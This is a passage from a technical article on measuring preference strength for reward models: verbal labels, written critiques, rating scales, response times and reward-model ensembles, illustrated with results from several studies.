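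| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement received 63 and 85 |

Neither translation nor a fixed response style can explain different scores for identical answers. But the causes in the table are less certain than the inconsistencies. The researchers assigned "no preference" largely when the content seemed to offer no basis for one, which mostly explains why all inconsistent ratings of generic content fell into this category. The 44 cases also include only pairs of scores at least 15 points apart, so they don't show how often people repeated their scores.

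PRISM's design suggests another explanation for some of these cases. At the start of a conversation, people usually saw answers from several models together. An annotator might give a plain greeting a high score beside a broken answer but a middling score beside a warmer greeting. The annotator would then have a stable preference between the answers but no fixed score for each one. That would be a reason to use comparisons, and it would not mean that the annotator had nothing to report.

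Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Scores for similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases, but this figure includes prompts that were not equally harmful. For the three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 29% of the differences were larger than 15 points and 17% larger than 30. One person scored two requests for help running a nuclear reactor without its safety systems at 100 and 0. Because the analysis compared differently worded prompts, it doesn't show how the wording of the scale affects people's answers.

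The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators err toward leniency rather than at random. However, random answers on a 100-point scale average about 50. If most of the prompts deserve ratings well above 50, people who answer partly at random will seem lenient even if they have no bias toward leniency. One way to test this would be to use a dataset of mostly harmless prompts, where the same people would seem too strict.

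The rival explanation applies to some tasks more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they expect the most trouble with political, moral and emotional questions. These are also the questions on which countries are most likely to disagree. They found that annotators' demographics explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so inconsistent people don't seem to be concentrated in particular groups.

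Showing annotators some of the same pairs again after a few days would help separate the two explanations. If annotators in each country repeat their own labels but the labels differ between countries, unstable preferences can't account for much of the difference. Repeating the pairs wouldn't show whether annotators in different countries were judging the same quality. One annotator could always take "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" while another always takes it to mean "informative". Both could be consistent, but their labels wouldn't be comparable, even with a better translation of "slightly better" or a correction for response style.

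## Training on written praise and criticism

If annotators write comments as well as choose labels, a developer can see which quality each annotator was judging. The developer can then convert each comment into a score or train the model directly on its text.

### Turning a teacher's remarks into rewards

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had people teach each other a simple game by chat. In each round, the learner steered a robot for eight seconds to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. Only the teacher could see the values, and after each round the teacher could write anything to the learner. Across 104 pairs playing ten rounds each, teachers praised or criticised the learner's play in 63% of rounds and described the shapes in 34%.

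The researchers then replaced the human learner with a program. It scored each remark with VADER, a tool that uses a word list to rate how positive a text is from −1 to 1, and multiplied the rating by 30.

| Remark | What the remark is about | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | the last round | +17 |
| "Top left would have been better" | shapes in that corner | +17 |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | light-blue squares | +13 |
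| "Not a good move" | the last round | −10 |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | yellow shapes | −16 |

A linear regression found the shape values that best explained these scores. Before any feedback, each shape's value was set to 0 with a variance of 25. Each score had a variance of only 0.5, so the regression treated it as almost exact. One remark scored at +13 raises the estimate for light-blue squares to 13 × 25/25.5, or 12.7, which is more than any shape in the game is worth. The same words also always get the same score, so the program can't learn that a particular teacher says "excellent" after every decent round.

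New human teachers working with this program achieved 34.7% of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds. Human learners had achieved 44.3%, though they could also see their points. A version of the program with two extra rules reached 42.8%. It counted a neutral remark such as "pink circles" as +15 and gave −30 to every kind of shape the teacher had not mentioned. The second rule treats silence as criticism, which resembles the assumption in the stick game described earlier that a speaker would have shown stronger evidence if there were any.

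The extra rules helped the program interpret what teachers left out, not how strongly they worded a remark. Sumers and colleagues didn't test whether the size of the scores mattered, for example by giving all positive remarks the same score. Their results show that a program can infer what people want from free comments, but not that the difference between "good" and "excellent" helped it do so.

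Sumers and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the shape values directly from comments and play. It reached 35.0% with live teachers and improved the most when its comments came from many teachers instead of one. They suspect the network was sensitive to how individual teachers wrote.

### What an explanation adds to a coarse label

A comment can also refine the label an annotator has chosen. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked eight crowdworkers how much information was missing from answers to questions about news articles. The workers labelled each answer "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" or "missing all" and explained their choice. GPT-4 then used the article, label and explanation to score the answer from 0 to 100.

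GPT-4 followed a rubric that deducted 5 to 30 points for minor omissions and at least 40 for a major one. Three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the judgments, and the researchers compared several methods with the experts' average scores. The table shows the average error in points.

| Method | "Missing minor" | "Missing major" | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed numbers for the labels (100, 70, 30, 0) | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
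| GPT-4's average score for each label (100, 78.6, 50.9, 0) | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4's score for each explanation | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4's score for each explanation, without the rubric | 15.6 | 19.8 | 12.9 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing better numbers for the labels. Replacing the fixed numbers with GPT-4's averages lowered the error from 10.1 to 8.4, and scoring each explanation separately lowered it only a little further, to 8.1. Part of the first gain is automatic, because an answer with minor omissions scores between 70 and 95 under the rubric, and the fixed value of 70 is at the bottom of that range.

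The explanations recovered some of the differences in strength that were lost when workers chose the same label. Among answers marked "missing minor", GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the experts' scores, while the experts' correlations with one another ranged from 0.51 to 0.62. However, counting the sentences that workers had marked as missing gave a correlation of 0.49. Among answers marked "missing major", GPT-4's correlation was only 0.20 and could be due to chance, but the experts hardly agreed with one another on these either.

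The method does less to reduce error, where people use different labels for the same strength. In one example, workers mentioned the same missing detail but disagreed about whether it was minor or major. With the fixed numbers, their scores would be 40 points apart. The rubric allows a smaller gap, but their scores would still be at least 10 points apart because a minor omission scores at least 70 and a major one at most 60.

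Agreement between workers stayed about the same after rescaling (the rank correlation went from 0.33 to 0.32). This is weak evidence that their disagreements were real, because the researchers left the scores for "complete" and "missing all" unchanged. These two labels made up 85% of the judgments, so overall agreement could hardly have changed.

Without the rubric, GPT-4's scores were less accurate than the fixed numbers. The explanation describes what is missing, but the rubric's author decides how many points to deduct for it, much as Meta chose a margin of 2 for "better".

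Both studies used tools that are now old. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes later methods. Some researchers use a separate model to turn comments into a reward for each token (a word or part of a word). Others have a language model write the reward function. Token-level rewards can show which part of an answer a critic disliked, but the developer still needs a rule for how much each fault should count.

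### Chain of Hindsight

Conditioning a model on comments avoids the need for such a rule. An early method, Chain of Hindsight, joins a request, a worse answer and a better answer into one training text, with a short phrase before each answer. The model learns to produce the answers but not the phrases. After training, the prompt includes a phrase such as "good" to request the better kind of answer.

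Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, trained a model with 6 billion parameters this way and compared it with one trained with RLHF. Human judges preferred its summaries in 45.3% of comparisons and the RLHF model's in 30.8%; the rest were ties. For dialogue, the figures were 36.9% and 23.4%.

The researchers turned the annotators' plain choices into text using templates picked at random, so the worse answer might follow "a bad answer is" or "a worse answer is", whatever the difference in quality. A model trained on enough of these examples should learn that "bad" and "worse" mean the same thing.

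More varied wording also helped little. When judges compared summaries from a model trained with the full set of phrases and one trained with simple good and bad labels, 74.3% of comparisons were ties. The full set won 15.1% and the simple labels 10.6% (the paper's text gives 14.1% and 11.6%). Both versions clearly beat RLHF, so most of the advantage seems to come from training on good and bad answers together, not from the wording.

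### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, replaced the templates with free comments. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy, a model that produces answers likely to receive a given comment. In the ideal case, the probability of an answer follows from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | request, comment) ∝ P₀(answer | request) × P(comment | request, answer)

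Here P₀ is the probability under the starting model, and the last term is the probability that the critic would write this comment about the answer. An answer becomes more likely if the critic would often describe it that way.

Training does not require calculating the last term. In the offline stage, the starting model answers a set of requests, a critic comments on the answers, and the model learns to predict each answer from the request and the comment. This step uses the same kind of loss as ordinary language-model training. Bad answers are also useful, because the model learns them as examples of what gets a bad comment.

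In the online stage, the developer adds a positive comment to each request and has the model generate new answers. The critic comments on these answers, and the model trains on the new comments. If the request included "clear and correct" but the critic writes "confused", the model learns to associate that answer with "confused".

Luo and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the critic. For each answer, the model wrote a casual comment like a user's, a more careful comment like a professional reviewer's, and a numerical score. The main baseline was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to a request and favours those that score above the group's average. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

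| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Comments, offline stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, offline and online stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

With both stages, training on comments matched the best results from numerical rewards. The leads of 0.3 points are too small to count as wins, especially since two of the mathematics benchmarks have only 30 problems each. GRPO was trained on GPT-5-nano's scores, and checking the answers directly might have given it a better signal.

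The method still used some scalar judgments. The researchers picked one correct and one incorrect answer per request for the offline stage, and they used the critic's numerical scores to decide which comments were positive enough to use as prompts.

### How the model responded to different comments

Luo and colleagues also prompted the offline model with four kinds of comment and measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The starting model scored 63.8%.

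| Comment in the prompt (shortened) | Accuracy | Answers containing code |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 23% |
| Correct and readable, but verbose | 61.1% | 46% |
| Correct and clear, but slightly verbose, with unnecessary code | 53.9% | 74% |
| Incoherent, incomplete and unfocused | 17.1% | 56% |

The model learned to tell praise from criticism. A version of the model trained to follow instructions, but not on these comments, scored between 76% and 78% whichever comment was in the prompt.

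Three of the comments call the answer correct, but accuracy was up to 14.6 points lower when the comment also included a complaint. The model may have treated a minor complaint as a sign of a worse answer, much as jurors treated weak support for guilt as a reason to doubt it. But writing code may also have caused mistakes on these problems, and the comments differ both in content and in how positive they are. To isolate the effect of strength, an experiment would have to change only the degree, for instance from "slightly verbose" to "very verbose".

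The style of the comments had a fairly small effect. In a smaller setup, training on casual comments gave a score of 32.8% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.3% for reviewer-style comments. This is encouraging for developers who want to use comments from ordinary users. But GPT-5-nano wrote both sets, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when hundreds of people use the same words in different ways.

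### Selective and generous praise

The formula for the feedback-conditional policy also shows how strongly a phrase affects training. For two answers to the same request, one good and one mediocre, it becomes

odds of the good answer after = odds before × P(comment | good answer) / P(comment | mediocre answer)

The last fraction is a likelihood ratio, like the ones forensic scientists use to weigh evidence. Its size depends on how selectively the critic uses the comment, not on how enthusiastic the comment sounds. The table gives four invented examples in which the model starts out equally likely to give a good or a mediocre answer.

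| Comment | Good answers that receive it | Mediocre answers that receive it | Odds multiplied by | Good answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Excellent", from a generous critic | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| "Excellent", from a selective critic | 20% | 2% | 10 | 91% |
| "Solid", from a critic who rarely praises | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% |
| "Fine", from a critic who has better words for good answers | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 25% |

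A word's effect on the model depends on how the critic uses it. "Solid" from one critic can improve the model as much as "excellent" from another. If a critic mostly uses "fine" for mediocre answers, prompting the model with "fine" makes it worse, even though the word is mildly positive.

If a dataset combines equal numbers of comments from the generous and the selective critic, 40% of good answers and 21% of mediocre ones are called "excellent". Good answers are then 1.9 times as likely as mediocre ones to get that label, compared with 1.5 times for the generous critic alone and 10 times for the selective critic. With equal numbers of good and mediocre answers, the generous critic writes 82% of the "excellent" comments, so the model mostly learns that critic's use of the word. Adding the critic's identity to the prompt could in principle let the model learn the two meanings separately, just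 as separate thresholds could account for annotators who use labels differently.

Some differences between critics are harmless. Suppose a third critic says "excellent" about 40% of good answers and 4% of mediocre ones. This critic uses the word twice as often as the selective one, but the ratio is still 10. The same would apply to a critic who praises answers to easy problems more often than answers to hard ones, as long as the ratio stays the same. Luo and colleagues argue that numerical rewards have inconsistent scales across tasks, and conditioning on comments does avoid that problem in this case.

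### A hidden reward

Conditioning on a comment still involves an implicit numerical reward. Luo and colleagues show that the ideal policy for a positive comment is the same as for reinforcement learning with log P(comment | request, answer) as the reward and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model (with β = 1). The generous critic's "excellent" corresponds to a reward gap of log 1.5, or about 0.4, and the selective critic's to log 10, or about 2.3. These gaps now depend on the critics' habits rather than the developer's choice.

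Whitfill and Slocum's objection that frequency and importance are different applies here too. A critic might write "no spelling mistakes" about 90% of answers without spelling mistakes and 1% of answers with them, so the comment multiplies the odds that an answer is free of them by 90. If the same critic often misses medical errors, they might write "safe advice" about 60% of safe answers and 30% of dangerous ones, so that comment only doubles the odds that an answer is safe. The spelling comment has the larger effect because the critic notices spelling more reliably, even though the medical advice matters far more.

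Online training can make these effects much larger. If the developer always uses the same positive comment and the model learns perfectly from each round, every round multiplies the odds by the same ratio again. The generous critic's "excellent" multiplies the starting odds by 1.5 after the offline stage and by 1.5⁶, or about 11, after five online rounds. Even weakly selective praise can eventually dominate, because the training formula for these rounds has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

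The same happens with qualities that the developer never meant to maximise. If a critic writes "concise" about 60% of short answers and 40% of long ones, each round also multiplies the odds of a short answer by 1.5. This may explain why, when Luo and colleagues included praise for conciseness in the prompts, the model's answers became shorter and shorter and training became unstable. They solved the problem by removing comments about length from the prompts, which was again a human decision about which praise should count.

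### What the model already thinks a word means

These calculations assume that each comment appears often enough for the model to learn how critics use it. A label such as "slightly better" appears thousands of times in a dataset, but a free-form comment may appear only once. The model then has to treat comments with similar meanings as related, relying on word meanings it learned from ordinary text before training on the critics' comments.

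Luo and colleagues rely on this prior knowledge. The starting model may rarely write an answer that deserves only praise, so the trained model has to combine what it learned from mixed comments, such as "correct but inefficient" and "efficient but wrong". They compare this to an image generator that was trained on separate images of bananas and surfers and can draw a banana surfing.

A drawback of training on written comments is that the model may interpret a word at its usual strength rather than the strength the critic intended. If a critic calls only the best answers "solid", a few examples may not be enough to override the word's more modest meaning in ordinary text. With more examples, the critic's usage should matter more, but no one appears to have measured how many are needed.

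### Whether words avoid the loss

In an example from Luo and colleagues, a critic might give 0.8 both to an answer that is correct but repetitive and to one that is compact but full of typos. A written comment preserves the reason for each score, which is lost when only the number is recorded. Experiments from 2026 suggest that such reasons can be valuable, although they provide little information about strength.

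Hübotter and colleagues developed a method in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. The model writes an answer, receives feedback, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token if it had known the feedback in advance. Training raises the probability of tokens that the feedback makes more likely and lowers the probability of the others. In one example, a program is supposed to list the numbers up to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Only the probabilities of the few tokens that set the end of the range change much.

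On a benchmark of programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy with this method and 41.2% with GRPO. Averaging the token-level signals into one number per answer worked less well than the full method but still beat GRPO. A single number can therefore be a better training signal if it reflects the text of the feedback and not only whether the answer passed.

The feedback could include error messages from the failed program and a correct solution from another of the model's attempts, so the gain didn't come from the text alone.

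| Feedback | Accuracy after 60 training steps |
|---|---|
| Error messages only | 39.9% |
| A correct solution only | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |

With only error messages, the model did about as well as one trained with GRPO. The messages were much more useful when paired with a correct solution, which is a worked example rather than a comment.

Error messages also differ from human comments because a message such as "division by zero" identifies a fault without indicating how serious it is, and it means the same thing every time. The experiment therefore supports keeping reasons in feedback but doesn't show whether a model can learn from comments such as "slightly unclear" and "very unclear". Hübotter and colleagues leave open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer, to future work.

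They also found that the method depends on how well a model can use feedback. It did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Combining the two methods helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt an 8-billion-parameter one.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) extends the evidence beyond programming. It reports improvements on reasoning puzzles, mathematics and creative writing over strong baselines, some of which also used text feedback. The models received comments during training but not during testing.

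Training on HelpSteer2's written justifications, however, produced lower accuracy than training on the choice alone. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained to follow critiques may also follow wrong ones. They add that no theory yet predicts when written feedback is worth its cost. To measure what is lost when a critique is reduced to a number, they suggest using rate-distortion theory, which describes how much information compression can preserve.

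### Words for the fault, numbers for the size

*More Than a Score* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, describes recent methods that combine written critiques with numerical rewards.

Written comments can help when numerical scores provide no signal. If a model trained with GRPO generates eight answers to a hard problem and all eight fail, each score equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them. *MulFeRL* (2026) adds written feedback in such cases so that the model can learn from its failed answers.

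In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a judge gives each answer both a reward and a comment. The model writes a second answer after reading the comment, and training uses the rewards for both answers. The comment influences the second answer, but the rewards determine how strongly training reinforces it.

In this arrangement the judge, not the model, has to put a number on how much stronger "excellent" is than "good". The method normalises rewards within each group of answers, but this doesn't correct a judge who scores the two too far apart.

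None of these experiments varied the strength of comments while keeping everything else the same. A developer could do this by having two critics comment on the same answers, one who uses "excellent" generously and one who uses it selectively. The developer would then train a separate model on each critic's comments and prompt both models with "excellent". If the models learn how each critic uses the word, the one trained on the selective critic's comments should give better answers. If both perform equally well, they are probably relying on what "excellent" means in ordinary text.

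## Sharper wording and response times as alternatives

Developers who distrust phrases such as "slightly better" can use more definite ones, or estimate the strength of a preference from a nonverbal signal such as response time. A labour platform tried more definite phrases and found them more informative than numbers.

### When almost everyone gets the top rating

Buyers in online marketplaces often give the highest rating by default. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation inflation*, trace this to buyers who don't want to harm a seller. These buyers feel pressure to rate above the average, which raises the average and pushes later buyers to rate even higher. The threshold for the top rating falls until good and excellent work both receive it.

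*Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2019) analysed a randomized experiment on a platform where clients hire freelancers. The platform added a question to its feedback form and varied the wording of the question and the answers. One version used numbers, and the others used adjectives or descriptive phrases, including phrases that compared the freelancer with others. Like the YouTube survey described earlier, these verbal scales were positively skewed, meaning they had more labels for good work than for bad work.

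On the numerical scale, 80.6% of ratings were the highest possible. On the verbal scales, the share was never above 35.8%.

Ratings would also spread out if clients answered at random, so Garg and Johari checked whether the new ratings reflected freelancers' quality. They compared the ratings with clients' decisions to rehire a freelancer and with estimates of quality from other versions of the question. The journal version of *Designing Informative Rating Systems* calls the verbal ratings "much more informative about seller quality".

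A comparison probably helps because it limits how many people can deserve the label. A client can give five stars to every freelancer who does a decent job, but can't truthfully say that each was better than most of the others, since fewer than half can be. A number also has no literal meaning that would make a generous rating false, whereas a client who calls ordinary work the best they have ever seen knows that it isn't true.

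### Choosing labels by how fast they reveal quality

Garg and Johari also developed a method for choosing the labels and their weights. It favours the scale that brings the platform's estimates towards the workers' true quality fastest as ratings accumulate.

A simplified case with two workers shows the idea. Suppose the platform counts only how often each worker gets the top label, which happens with probability p₁ for the better worker and p₂ for the other. After n ratings each, the chance of ranking them wrongly falls roughly as e^(−rn), where

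r = −2 log(√(p₁p₂) + √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)))

The probabilities below are invented, but the first two rows have averages close to those in the experiment.

| Scale | Better worker gets the top label | Other worker gets the top label | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 85% | 75% | 0.016 |
| Phrases | 50% | 20% | 0.105 |
| Phrases chosen at random | 35% | 35% | 0 |

With numbers, the platform would need six to seven times as many ratings to rank the two workers as reliably. The last row has the same overall share of top ratings as the second, but its ratings provide no information for ranking the workers, however many the platform collects.

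The best label also depends on which workers the platform wants to tell apart. A superlative can separate excellent work from good work, but it does little to separate mediocre work from bad work, because neither receives it.

Learned thresholds, discussed in connection with HelpSteer, keep the existing labels and estimate the distances between them. Garg and Johari's method instead chooses the labels, which requires some measure of true quality. A platform can use rehiring decisions as that measure, while a language model developer might use repeated judgments or Whitfill and Slocum's dollar amounts.

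### Whether the gain would last and carry over

Clients might learn to be generous with the new phrases too. Filippas and colleagues describe ratings that become less informative over the long run, so early results from a new scale can't show whether it will stay informative. The experiment also added its question to an existing form, and clients may feel more pressure to inflate a rating once it is the main one that future customers see.

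Annotators who compare AI answers have no seller to protect, so this pressure should be weaker for them. Ratings also didn't cluster at the top label for preference strength, "significantly better", in Llama 2's later batches, where annotators used it less and less. Sharper wording may therefore improve preference data less than it improved ratings on the labour platform.

A scale that ranks workers more accurately doesn't necessarily measure how far apart they are, because its labels are still ordinal. The meaning of a comparison also depends on whom the client has hired before. A client who has hired only excellent people may call an excellent freelancer average, while a client who has had worse luck may call the same freelancer outstanding. This variation is error in the sense used earlier, separate from the loss that the new wording reduced.

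The equivalent for preference labels would be a phrase such as "a bigger difference than in most pairs I have judged". It would stop annotators from using the strongest label for everything. But if the model improved and its answers became more alike, the phrase would come to mean a smaller difference.

### What a quick choice can reveal

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) also compares pairs with other pairs, but without asking the annotator to do so. It uses any signal that tends to rise or fall with preference strength. The main example is response time, since people often choose faster when they have a strong preference.

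Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model. A person gathers noisy evidence about two options and decides once it favours one of them strongly enough. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster. The table uses the model's standard formulas, with strength in arbitrary units and time relative to that of a person with no preference.

| Preference strength | Chooses the preferred option | Average decision time |
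|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When preference strength rises from 2 to 4, choices hardly change, but decision time roughly halves. Response times could therefore help most on pairs for which nearly everyone picks the same answer, since choices alone are least informative there.

Response times, like choice frequencies, can fail to reflect how much a difference matters. An annotator may spot a spelling mistake in a second but need a minute to find a wrong drug dose. If faster choices are treated as stronger preferences, the spelling mistake would seem to matter more.

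### How ResponseRank works

People read and decide at different speeds, so five seconds may be quick for one annotator and slow for another. Kaufmann and colleagues trust response times only for ranking pairs within a comparable group. The method has five steps:

1. The developer groups the comparisons, for example by annotator, or by annotator and text length.
2. Within each comparison, the developer puts the preferred answer first.
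3. The developer sorts each group from fastest to slowest choice, and adds an artificial item with a reward gap of 0 at the end.
4. The reward model scores the answers, which gives a reward gap for every comparison.
5. Training makes the observed order more probable under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings.

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of picks. For a quick choice with gap g₁, a slow choice with gap g₂ and the artificial item, the probability of the correct order is

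P = e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1) × e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator is e⁰, the term for the artificial item. Because this item comes last, training pushes both gaps above zero, so the reward model also learns which answer won. The loss is −log P.

| Gap for the quick choice | Gap for the slow choice | Bradley-Terry loss, both pairs | ResponseRank loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
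| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.44 | 1.53 |

The Bradley-Terry loss is the same in the first and last rows, but ResponseRank's loss more than doubles when the slow choice has the larger gap. If a group contains only one comparison, the two losses are identical, so developers can include comparisons that have no strength signal.

The method uses only the order of the response times, so nobody has to decide how to convert seconds into points of reward. That order can still constrain the distances between scores. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, and the gap between A and B ranks as the larger of the two, then B's score must be closer to C's than to A's. With enough such constraints, and under assumptions that Kaufmann and colleagues take from a 1955 theorem, only one interval scale fits, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The result holds only if the signal puts the true differences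 in the right order.

Developers can also use verbal labels as the signal by ranking them only within each annotator's judgments. Annotator A's "better" then ranks above A's "slightly better" but is never compared with B's labels, so the annotators' different thresholds don't matter and don't need to be estimated. However, this also removes real differences between the sets of pairs they judged, for instance if A's pairs differed more than B's.

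### Results with simulated response times

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with known preference strengths. Each run had 50 training comparisons, split into five groups with different speeds. To measure how well a model learned preference strength, they correlated the sizes of its reward gaps with the true sizes, ignoring which answer won. A correlation of 0 means the model learned nothing about strength, and 1 is perfect. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

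| Simulated judges | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without groups | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Random errors in choices and times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The Bradley-Terry model already learned a good deal about preference strength from choices alone, and response times added more information. The share of correctly predicted choices also rose, by 4.4, 3.9 and 1.4 percentage points. ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83% of the data.

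The groups were essential. The paper's text describes the version without them as slightly above the baseline, but its detailed results put that version below the Bradley-Terry model in all three settings. However, the simulated speeds varied so much that a slow group could easily take ten times as long as a fast one. When all groups had the same speed, grouping made little difference.

In these simulations, response times depended on preference strength by design. The results show that ResponseRank can use such a signal, but not that annotators' response times contain one.

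### Results with real annotators

Kaufmann and colleagues compared several signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers. Each pair has four annotations, which record how long the annotator took and whether the preference was "slight" or "clear". For each pair, the researchers trained on the choice of one randomly picked annotator, and they averaged the results over 30 runs.

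| Strength signal | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| "Slight" or "clear" | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 80.0 | 55.6 |

Response time did no better than a random order, and both were worse than using no signal. The recorded time included more than the choice itself, because annotators also rated separate qualities and wrote justifications. For a typical annotator, time had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the length of the texts but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators, which the researchers used as a proxy for true preference strength. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05, since longer texts also tended to produce slightly less agreement.

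Careless annotators may also have been a problem, because they finish quickly and the method treats a quick choice as a strong preference. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that low-quality work by fast annotators could explain why the version without groups did worse than a random order on MultiPref's own test pairs.

The verbal labels were more useful than response times here, but their gain of 0.6 points over the Bradley-Terry model could be due to chance (p = 0.41). About a third of the comparisons could not be paired with one that the same annotator had labeled differently, so their labels had no effect. This direct test gives only weak support for ranking labels within each annotator.

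Agreement gave the only clear gain, at 3 points. It matched the Bradley-Terry model's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four judgments instead of one, so it used 2.8 times as many judgments in total. Agreement also relies on verbal labels. The researchers counted a "clear" preference as 1 and a "slight" one as 0.5, subtracted the votes for the other answer, and divided by four. Two clear votes and one slight vote for an answer, with one slight vote against it, give (2 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.5. Results changed little when a slight vote counted as 0.25 or 0.75.

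A fairer comparison trains the Bradley-Terry model with the same agreement scores used as soft labels. This raised its RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. The order of the scores was therefore more useful than their exact values, at least in this dataset. But ranking makes a model sensitive to a bad signal. When the researchers shuffled half of the agreement scores, the full method scored below the Bradley-Terry model. Rankings of only two comparisons were much less affected.

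Kaufmann and colleagues did not train a language model with these rewards. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks, such as making an animal run, using the true differences in reward as the strength signal. The agents usually did better with ResponseRank, but each setting had only five runs, so many of the differences in performance could be due to chance.

### Ten reward models as judges of strength

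An earlier approach measured preference strength from plain choices alone. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same human choices in different orders. For each pair, they used the average of the ten reward gaps as the preference strength and the spread of the gaps as a measure of how much the models disagreed.

The average gap was 9.16 for a pair in which the annotator preferred a refusal to give out a singer's home address over an answer that supplied it. It was 0.0027 for two nearly identical questions about a user's running plans. About a quarter of all pairs had a negative average, so the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though their training data included the annotator's choice.

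The researchers checked the estimates by asking GPT-4 to choose between the same pairs. It agreed with the original annotators on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest estimated strength, 54.4% of pairs near zero and 16.4% of the 500 lowest. These results support using negative averages to find mistaken labels, but they are weaker evidence about strength, because GPT-4 might agree just as often when a difference is obvious but trivial.

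The models disagreed most on pairs with strongly positive or strongly negative gaps and less on pairs in between, so their disagreement did not identify weak preferences. A developer who treated disagreement as a sign of a weak preference would discount many of the clearest pairs.

The researchers then used the average gap as a margin, so each pair got its own value instead of one of Llama 2's four. (The printed formula, presumably by mistake, places the margin outside the logistic function, where it would not affect training.) They report that margins improved reward-model accuracy. But when they trained language models without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the version with margins alone drifted rapidly late in training, just as the ordinary version did. Training was stable only when they also reversed or softened the labels that seemed unreliable based on the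 ten models' scores.

All ten models learned from the same annotators. If those annotators favoured long answers, each model would probably score long answers higher. Averaging the scores would keep that bias and remove only the noise from training on the data in different orders. Using the average gap as a margin can then strengthen the bias, because the next reward model has to separate long and short answers by at least as much as the first ten did.

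A large gap may also mean that a pair was easy to learn. When the researchers trained a model on only the strongest tenth of the pairs, its training loss fell quickly while its loss on new pairs rose. They suspect such pairs contain simple patterns a model can pick up without learning what makes an answer good.

### Which errors each source brings

| Source of strength | What it requires | What else can change it |
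|---|---|---|
| Verbal label | One extra click | The annotator's thresholds, the language and the scale |
| Response time | A clock that covers only the choice | Reading length, attention, and how easy the difference is to spot |
| Agreement among annotators | Several judgments of each pair | Trivial differences that everyone notices, and biases that annotators share |
| Ensemble of reward models | Training several models | Biases in the original labels, and patterns that are easy to learn |

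Grouping responses by annotator can remove stable differences in how fast people answer or how they use labels. It can't correct for an annotator whose attention drifts during the day, because that person's quick careless choices and quick confident ones fall in the same group. Agreement between annotators and ensembles don't depend on any one person's habits, but they are still closer to measuring how predictable a choice is than how much it matters.

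MultiPref was a poor test of response time because its recorded times also included other work. A better test would hide the strength labels and comment box until the annotator had chosen an answer, and record the time of that first click. Developers could then rank the same pairs by time and by label, and check which ranking better predicts whether annotators repeat their choices a few days later. The measurement would still include reading time unless the annotator read both answers before timing began.
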